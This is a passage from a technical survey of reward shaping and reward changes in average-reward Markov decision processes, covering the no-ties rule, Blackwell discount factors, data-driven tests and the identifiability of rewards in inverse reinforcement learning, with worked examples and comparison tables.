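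Apart from positive scaling, the only universally safe change is therefore to add a reward whose expected value the agent cannot influence. Suppose the delivery robot's state includes the weather, and the designer sets Φ to 5 in dry weather and 0 in rain. Shaping adds 5 when the rain stops and subtracts 5 when it starts. Since the robot cannot affect the weather, this potential meets the condition at every order. But it gives the robot no guidance, because all actions in a state have the same expected shaping reward.

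Shaping that guides the agent has to rely on some knowledge of the original task. The most useful fact is whether the task's optimality equation has ties.

### The no-ties rule

If only one action in each state attains the maximum in the optimality equation of a unichain model, the single Bellman-optimal policy is also the only bias-optimal and the only Blackwell-optimal one. Undiscounted shaping leaves the gaps between actions unchanged, so this policy remains the only optimal one under all three criteria, however large or misleading the potential is.

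In the printer-and-mail task, for example, the first step of the printer round falls short by 5 and the robot has no other choices to make, so the mail round is the only Blackwell-optimal policy under every potential.

When policies tie, whether a potential is safe depends on the conditions in the previous sections. A difference in average potential can reverse the policies' order, as moving the payment date did in the admission queue. If the averages are equal, a later coefficient can still reverse the order or create a new tie.

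The rule also holds in communicating models where a policy passes the uniqueness test described earlier. Shaping changes this policy's bias by −Φ plus a constant, so the gaps used in the test stay the same.

It does not hold in every multichain model. In Grześ's example with two goals, the two actions in the initial state have values of 0 and 100 when h is set to 0 at both goals. Unequal potentials at the goals reverse the preference between these actions even though they are not tied.

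The rule also does not cover temporary rewards other than undiscounted shaping. In Lewis and Puterman's example, taking the first reward of 100 is the only Bellman-optimal choice. A one-off penalty of 200 on that action makes the other action the only Bellman-optimal choice, although all the gains remain 1.

### Testing for ties with data

So far we have assumed that the designer knows the transition probabilities and rewards. If these must be estimated from data, ties limit what an algorithm can establish. Boone and Tuynman (AISTATS 2026) prove that an algorithm can stop with a guaranteed answer only if the Bellman-optimal policy is unique, whichever criterion it targets. They also prove the converse, that if this policy is unique, an algorithm can identify it in finite time with any chosen level of confidence.

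Their definition of Bellman optimality requires a policy's own gain and bias to satisfy the optimality equation, whereas the definition here requires the policy's actions to attain the maximum for a solution h. The two are equivalent in unichain models, because the bias of a policy that takes maximising actions differs from h only by a constant.

The theorem covers communicating models, though, where the definitions can disagree. In the two-room model with all rewards equal to 0, shaping with potentials of 0 and 1 gives a reward of 1 for crossing to the second room and −1 for crossing back. Every solution of the optimality equation then has h(first room) = h(second room) + 1, and always staying attains the maximum in that equation. But the bias of always staying is 0 in both rooms. Under that bias, crossing from the first room has value 1 and staying there has value 0, so always staying is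 not Bellman-optimal in Boone and Tuynman's sense.

An arbitrarily small change to the model can make any Bellman-optimal policy with a single recurrent class the only gain-optimal policy. The change first subtracts a tiny amount from the reward of every action the policy does not take. It then adds a small chance of random jumps between states and adjusts the rewards to compensate. If several policies tie, models arbitrarily close to the original therefore have different gain-optimal policies. Finite data cannot rule out all of these models, so ties prevent a guaranteed answer.

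Boone and Tuynman's algorithm, HOPE, explores at random and estimates the model. After t steps, it treats actions separated by a gap smaller than t^(−1/4) as possibly tied and uses the higher-order criteria to choose between them. Its probability of recommending a wrong policy tends to zero, but when there are ties, nobody can tell from the data when the recommendation has become reliable.

If the Bellman-optimal policy is unique, HOPE can stop once its estimates are accurate enough. The required accuracy depends on the smallest gap, the range of the bias and the time the optimal policy takes to reach a recurrent state. For example, a model might have 10 states and 20 state-action pairs, rewards between 0 and 1, a smallest gap of 0.1, a bias range of 2 and an expected time of 10 steps to reach a recurrent state. By HOPE's formula, the estimates would have to be within about 0.0006 of the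 truth. At 95% confidence, this takes roughly 800 million visits to every pair, so the guarantee may be impractical even in a small model.

For a designer testing a reward change, the consequences depend on the kind of change.

- For undiscounted shaping, it is enough to establish that the original reward has a unique Bellman-optimal policy. The no-ties rule then covers every potential.
- For any other change, the designer has to identify the optimal policy under both rewards and compare the two. Both rewards need a unique Bellman-optimal policy.
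- If the original reward has ties, more data will not settle the question. But the designer may know from the design of the task that a tie is exact, for instance because two buttons do the same thing, and this kind of knowledge lies outside the theorem.

A designer who can accept a small loss of average reward doesn't need to resolve ties. Zurek and Chen study the simple approach of estimating the transition probabilities from samples and solving the estimated model. For known rewards between 0 and 1, a policy within ε of the best gain requires a number of samples proportional to

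S × A × D × log(SA/δ)/ε²,

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, δ is the permitted probability of failure, and D is the longest expected time needed to get from one state to another by the fastest policy. The designer can run this policy alongside one trained on the changed reward, score both with the original reward, and see how much gain the change has cost. Halving ε takes four times as many samples. The comparison does not test bias or Blackwell optimality.

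### The Blackwell discount factor

When the model is known, the designer can test Blackwell optimality by solving a discounted problem with γ close enough to 1. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) describes how the discount factors from 0 to 1 divide into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal policy, so the designer needs a γ in the last segment.

Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor γ_bw as the smallest value above which the discount-optimal policies are exactly the Blackwell-optimal ones. γ_bw can be higher than the threshold from which a particular Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal. In one of their examples, the only Blackwell-optimal action is optimal from γ = 1/2 upwards, but γ_bw is 3/4 because another action ties with it there. Solving the problem at γ = 3/4 could return the other action, which is not Blackwell-optimal.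 Earlier papers, including those of Dewanto and Gallagher, used the same symbol for the lower threshold.

The Blackwell discount factor depends on the reward, so *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) writes it as a function of the reward vector. Multiplying the reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it does not change the factor, but undiscounted shaping can.

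A two-state example from Grand-Clément and Petrik makes this easy to calculate. In the first state, the agent can stay for a reward of 0 or move, for a reward of −1, to an absorbing state that gives a small reward e per step. Moving is worth −1 + γe/(1 − γ), which is positive when γ is above 1/(1 + e). Shaping the reward with potential 0 in the first state and φ in the second changes only the reward for moving, from −1 to −1 + φ. For φ up to 1, the threshold becomes (1 − φ)/(1 − φ + e). The results below use e = 0.01.

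| Potential φ of the second state | Reward for moving | Blackwell discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| −9 | −10 | 0.9990 |
| 0 (no shaping) | −1 | 0.9901 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9091 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Moving is Blackwell-optimal in every row. But an agent with a discount factor of 0.995 moves when there is no shaping reward and stays put when φ is −9. A designer who chose γ before adding the shaping reward should therefore recheck γ.

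The threshold can also jump. It rises towards 1 as e falls towards 0, but at e = 0 staying is best at every γ, so the threshold is 0. Boone and Tuynman point out that such discontinuities make the threshold hard to use with noisy estimates.

Grand-Clément and Petrik give a general upper bound for a model with |S| states and largest absolute reward r_max:

γ_bw < 1 − 1/[2N^(N/2+2) (L + 1)^N], where N = 2|S| − 1 and L = 2|S| r_max m^(2|S|) 4^|S|.

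The theorem describes m as the largest number of bits in any entry of the model, but the proof uses m to clear fractions, which requires a common denominator of the rewards and probabilities. The proof treats γ_bw as a root of a polynomial that also has a root at 1 and applies a known lower bound on the distance between two roots.

Allamigeon and colleagues obtain a much tighter bound by comparing only policies that differ in a single state. For n states, whole-number rewards between −W and W, and transition probabilities with common denominator M, they prove that

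(1 − γ_bw)/γ_bw ≥ 1/(4W M^(n−1) B),

where B is the largest binomial coefficient for n + 1. To apply either bound to the unshaped example, multiply the rewards by 100, which makes them −100, 0 and 1. The true threshold is 0.9901. The newer bound guarantees that γ = 0.9992 is high enough, while the older one requires a γ within about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of 1.

Some models need a discount factor extremely close to 1. Allamigeon and colleagues construct one in which an agent can do nothing or take a penalty to attempt a sequence of stages. Failing any stage sends it back to the start, and completing them all earns 1 per step forever. With nine stages, a success probability of 1/10 at each and a penalty of 1 per attempt, γ_bw is within a billionth of 1.

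The bounds give a complete test for any reward change in a known model. The test uses a γ above γ_bw for both the original and the changed reward. The change preserves the Blackwell-optimal policies if and only if the exact solutions of the two discounted problems have the same maximising actions in every state. Although 1 − γ may be tiny, its number of digits grows only polynomially with the size of the model. Linear programming can therefore solve both problems in polynomial time, as Grand-Clément and Petrik show.

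### Multichain models

This test also works in multichain models, because neither bound requires assumptions about which states the agent can reach. Allamigeon and colleagues also give the first bounds on the discount factors needed for gain optimality, bias optimality and each later order of optimality in multichain models with random transitions.

Methods that learn from data achieve less. The algorithm for gain in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* produces gain-optimal policies after a finite time, but does not indicate when it has reached that point. It divides the model into regions that do not depend on rewards, so a designer can reuse the division when testing several reward changes.

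The paper's algorithm for bias first subtracts the optimal gain from each reward, which keeps the values bounded, and then estimates discounted values with γ close to 1. Choosing the best actions according to these values is enough in principle, but it requires very accurate estimates because the differences between tied actions vanish as γ approaches 1. In the two-loop example, one trip round loop B lowers the discounted value by only 2(1 − γ), or 0.002 at γ = 0.999, so the estimates would have to be at least that accurate. The algorithm therefore has a second stage that compares long-run averages of the estimated bias. A small experiment with five random seeds supported this explanation.

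*Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* describes a model-free method, but it guarantees a near-optimal gain only relative to policies that give every action a positive probability. That restriction can exclude the best policies. For example, if a good room has a one-way exit to a worse one, an agent that takes the exit with positive probability on each step will eventually leave the good room permanently.

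### Comparison of the changes

The table applies to continuing tasks in finite unichain models. "Yes" means the change preserves the optimal policies for every original reward. Discounted shaping uses one fixed discount factor γ₀. A temporary reward is one whose total stays bounded under every policy.

| Change | Gain | Bias | Blackwell | Fixed γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive scaling | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
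| Constant added at every step | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Undiscounted shaping | Yes | If there are no ties, or the tied policies have equal average potentials | If there are no ties, or the potential has equal coefficients at every order under the tied policies | Not in general |
| Discounted shaping | Not in general | Not in general | Not in general | Yes, if γ = γ₀ |
| Other temporary reward | Yes | Not in general | Not in general | Not in general |

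## What average-optimal behaviour reveals about the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for rewards that would explain an agent's behaviour. Researchers use it to study the goals of people or animals, and to train machines from demonstrations when nobody can write down a suitable reward. If a reward change leaves the optimal policy the same, the old and new rewards explain that policy equally well, so the earlier results on safe changes also describe which rewards we cannot tell apart by observing optimal behaviour.

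### When the policy is known only to be gain-optimal

Suppose an observer knows the transition probabilities and sees an agent follow a gain-optimal policy in a unichain model. Let x\*(s,a) be the long-run frequencies of that policy. A reward r could have produced the behaviour exactly when

sum of x\*(s,a) r(s,a) ≥ sum of x(s,a) r(s,a)

for the frequencies x of every deterministic policy. Many rewards always satisfy these inequalities. For example, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that a constant reward makes every action optimal.

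In the earlier three-state model, the agent can go round the short loop 1 → 2 → 1 or the long loop 1 → 2 → 3 → 1. If it takes the short loop, the observer learns only that

(r₁₂ + r₂₁)/2 ≥ (r₁₂ + r₂₃ + r₃₁)/3,

where r₁₂ is the reward for moving from 1 to 2, and so on. This is one inequality for four unknown rewards. State 3 is transient under the observed policy, and its reward r₃₁ appears only on the right, as part of what the long loop would earn. The inequality therefore limits how high r₃₁ can be, given the other rewards, but r₃₁ could be minus a million. If a state is transient under every policy, its rewards have weight zero on both sides, and the behaviour says nothing about them at all.

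The optimality equation gives a formula for all the rewards that fit. They are the rewards of the form

r(s,a) = g + h(s) − E h(s′) − m(s,a),

where g and h are arbitrary, and the penalty m(s,a) is never negative and is zero wherever x\*(s,a) is positive. Any such reward makes the observed policy gain-optimal, because averaging cancels the terms in h and leaves g minus the average penalty. Conversely, if the policy is gain-optimal, take g and h from the optimality equation and let m be the gaps. Their average under the policy is zero, so each gap is zero on every pair the policy keeps using.

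The penalties can be positive even for actions that the policy takes in its transient states. If the observer knows that the policy is Bellman-optimal, those penalties must be zero too. In Lewis and Puterman's example, an observer who knows this and sees the agent take action a in the start state can infer that the reward for a is at least as large as the reward for b. An observer who knows only that the policy is gain-optimal can infer nothing about either reward.

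### An agent that sometimes takes worse actions

An agent that always takes the best action does not reveal how much worse the others are. We learn more from an agent that chooses better actions more often but does not always choose the best one. The usual model is entropy regularisation, in which the agent receives a bonus of −log π(a|s) for taking action a in state s, where π(a|s) is the probability of that choice. The agent maximises the long-run average of reward plus bonus, and it spreads its choices because rarer actions bring a larger bonus.

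For unichain models, Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017), in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, derived an optimality equation for such agents. With the bonus above, it is

h(s) = log of the sum over a of exp[r(s,a) − g + E h(s′)],

where g is now the best average of reward plus bonus. The optimal policy is

π(a|s) = exp[r(s,a) − g + E h(s′) − h(s)].

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

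r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + g + h(s) − E h(s′).

The observer can estimate π from the agent's choices, but g and h can take any values, because π is optimal for all of them. If r is built from the formula, another policy μ receives a reward plus bonus of log π(a|s) − log μ(a|s) + g + h(s) − E h(s′) at each step. The terms in h cancel in the long-run average. The average of log π − log μ over the actions μ takes is never positive, and it is zero only if μ matches π in the states it keeps visiting. So no policy can average more than g, and π averages exactly g.

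If two rewards explain the same policy, their difference is therefore c + E Φ(s′) − Φ(s) for some constant c and potential Φ. Conversely, adding any such term to a reward leaves the regularised policy unchanged. This is the class of changes that shift every policy's gain equally, so the behaviour of one regularised agent reveals how all policies rank by gain, including policies the agent never follows. The ranking holds only for the transition probabilities in the observed model. (In states that are transient under every policy, the formula also assumes that the agent's choices obey the optimality equation, which the average alone doesn't require.)

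The formula assumes that the size of the bonus is known. If the bonus is −λ log π(a|s) with λ unknown, the log term is multiplied by λ, and the behaviour also leaves the scale of the reward undetermined. The estimate is also noisy for rare actions. If an agent takes an action twice in 1,000 visits to a state instead of once, the estimated reward for that action rises by log 2, or about 0.69.

### Two rewards with the same behaviour

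The following model has two states with two actions each. In state 1, the agent can stay or go to state 2. In state 2, it can return to state 1 through door A or door B. The table gives the observed policy and two rewards that explain it. The first has g = 0 and h = 0 in both states. The second has g = 2, h(1) = 0 and h(2) = 3.

| Action | Probability | First reward | Second reward | Difference |
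|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in 1 | 3/4 | −0.29 | 1.71 | +2 |
| Go to 2 | 1/4 | −1.39 | −2.39 | −1 |
| Return through A | 2/3 | −0.41 | 4.59 | +5 |
| Return through B | 1/3 | −1.10 | 3.90 | +5 |

The two rewards differ by a constant of 2 plus undiscounted shaping with Φ(1) = 0 and Φ(2) = −3. The agent could choose by looking only at the next reward under the first, but under the second, going to state 2 looks much worse until the agent returns and recovers the loss. The gain of always staying rises by 2, from −0.29 under the first reward to 1.71 under the second, as does the gain of always going and returning through A, from −0.90 to 1.10.

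Cao and colleagues observe that many inverse methods implicitly treat the agent as short-sighted. In this example, such a method would return the first reward even if the second were the true one.

### Adding a second policy

For a regularised agent that discounts by γ, Cao and colleagues prove that the rewards consistent with its policy are

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE v(s′),

where v is an arbitrary function of the state and turns out to be the agent's value function. There is again one free number per state. As with the two kinds of shaping, the last two terms tend to their average-reward counterparts as γ approaches 1 if v(s) = g/(1 − γ) + h(s).

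*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result by showing that in tasks of fixed length, the remaining ambiguity is potential shaping plus changes to rewards that the expert never encounters. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, use a least-squares rule to pick a unique reward from the discounted class. They acknowledge that this does not remove the ambiguity about which reward the agent had.

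A second policy can remove it. Cao and colleagues prove that if two agents have the same reward but different discount factors or transition probabilities, their policies can determine the reward up to a constant. The condition is that the equation

w(s) − γE w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ w̃(s′) for every state and action

holds only if w or w̃ is constant, where the tildes mark the second agent's discount factor and transitions. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) puts this in terms of shaping: the reward stays ambiguous if non-trivial potentials, one for each environment, produce the same shaped reward.

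*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano et al., 2022) gives an easier test of the condition for the case where the transitions are the same and only the discount factors differ. The test uses a matrix formed by subtracting each other action's transition matrix from the first action's and stacking the differences. The reward is determined up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank |S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. It has this rank exactly when constants are the only functions u for which E u(s′) is the same for every action in each state.

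One average-reward policy and one discounted policy work equally well, under the same condition. Suppose r and r + D both explain the two policies. The average-reward policy requires D(s,a) = c + k(s) − E k(s′), and the discounted one requires D(s,a) = w(s) − γE w(s′). Let u = k − γw. Equating the two expressions gives

E u(s′) = c + k(s) − w(s).

The right side does not depend on the action. If the rank condition holds, u must therefore be a constant b, so k = γw + b. Substituting this gives b = c + γw(s) + b − w(s), so w(s) = c/(1 − γ) in every state, and D is the constant c.

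The condition is also necessary in a unichain model. Suppose some non-constant u satisfies E u(s′) = m(s) for every action. Then w = (u − m)/(1 − γ) and k = u + γw satisfy both requirements with c = 0, and the resulting D is not constant.

The two-door model passes the test because staying and going lead to different states. At γ = 0.9, an agent with the first reward still goes to state 2 with probability 25%, but an agent with the second reward goes with probability about 20.6%. An observer who sees 25% from the average-reward agent and 20.6% from the discounted one can solve the equations to find that h(2) − h(1) = 3, which leaves only the constant g undetermined.

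This calculation is sensitive to small errors. If the observer records 21% instead of 20.6%, the answer falls from 3 to 2.73. The sensitivity increases as γ approaches 1, because the two agents then behave almost identically. Cao and colleagues warn that, in practice, the equations need to be well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the data do not cause large errors in the solution.

The two-loop model fails the test. States 0 and 2 must have the same u because the agent chooses between them, but u can take any value in state 1. Adding 5 to the rewards for both moves out of state 1 and subtracting 5 from the rewards for both moves back doesn't affect behaviour under either criterion, because the agent has to alternate. Models also fail if they have a variable that evolves independently of everything else, such as the weather in the delivery example. Rolland and colleagues prove that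 no number of experts is enough in such models, even if the variable evolves differently for each expert.

An observer who treats an average-reward agent as a discounting one can wrongly reject the true reward. If the second reward is true, an observer who assumes γ = 0.9 will expect the agent to go to state 2 about 20.6% of the time, see it do so 25% of the time, and reject that reward. The argument with u shows that, under the rank condition, an observer who makes this mistake will accept the true reward only if h is constant. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) finds a similar problem when several experts discount differently and the observer assumes the wrong factors.

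### Algorithms for average-reward inverse learning

Earlier inverse methods generally assumed that the expert discounted reward by a known factor. Wu, Ke and Wu (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with the Average Reward Criterion*, dropped this assumption. Their algorithm, Inverse Policy Mirror Descent, repeats the following steps:

- Run the current policy and estimate its relative action values under the current guess at the reward.
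- Move the policy towards actions with higher values, while keeping some randomness.
- Adjust the guess to raise the expert's average reward relative to the learner's.

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the last step stops changing the weights when the learner's long-run average of each feature equals the expert's.

The algorithm provably needs on the order of 1/ε² steps to come within ε of a stationary point, apart from an error caused by inaccurate value estimates. At a stationary point, small changes to the reward parameters no longer help, but it may not be the best solution. The proof requires every policy's Markov chain to be ergodic, so it doesn't cover general unichain or multichain models.

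In experiments with five simulated robots, the new method's learned policies scored higher than those of two earlier methods, IQ-Learn and f-IRL, on four tasks. On the humanoid task, the new method scored 7,379, compared with 3,580 for f-IRL and 7,137 for the expert. On the four-legged Ant task, f-IRL scored 5,460, compared with 4,053 for the new method.

Wu and colleagues' method also recovered rewards with smaller errors than IQ-Learn in a pendulum task and a lunar-landing task. They measured error by the span of the difference between the learned and true rewards, which is the largest difference minus the smallest. Adding a constant to a reward does not change this error, but shaping can. The two rewards in the two-door example, for instance, are 5 − (−1) = 6 apart, although they produce the same behaviour. A large span error therefore does not show that a method has explained the behaviour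 badly, though a small one is good evidence that it has found the reward.

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to large populations in which each agent responds to the overall distribution of states. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, the problem is convex, and under a further condition on the features and transitions, gradient descent converges to the solution at a geometric rate. For a more flexible class of rewards, they prove that the gradient tends to zero.

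The first method's first test uses a model of spreading malware, where each agent has one of ten severity levels and can repair its machine or do nothing. The expert repairs at level 0.5 and above. The learned policy does nearly the same, with its largest error at level 0.5, where it repairs with probability 0.86 instead of 1. In a second test, on choosing between two service providers, the largest error in any action probability is about 0.065.

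Both tests compare policies and state frequencies, not rewards. In the malware model, the behaviour could not have revealed all the reward weights. The true reward has a weight of −0.1 on an agent's own severity and −1 on its severity multiplied by the population average. That average is fixed at about 0.317 in the data, so the two terms combine into a weight of about −0.417 on severity. Weights of −0.417 and 0, respectively, would explain the expert equally well, but they would predict different behaviour if the population average changed.

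### Why matching behaviour does not settle bias or Blackwell optimality

Perfectly matching an average-reward agent's behaviour still does not determine the potential, which can affect which policy is bias-optimal. In the two-loop example, shaping swapped the loops' reward sequences, which made loop B bias-optimal and Blackwell-optimal instead of loop A. But a regularised average-reward agent in state 1 chooses each loop with probability 1/2 both before and after the swap.

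In the admission queue, too, a regularised gatekeeper who maximises average reward admits customers with the same probabilities whether they pay on entry or on completion. An observer who sees only these decisions cannot tell which of the two tied limits is bias-optimal, because that depends on when customers pay.

By the no-ties rule, this ambiguity is harmless if the original task has a unique Bellman-optimal policy. If there are ties, the observer needs other information, such as when the reward arrives. A discounted policy for the same reward is also enough if the rank condition holds, because the policy then determines the reward up to a constant.
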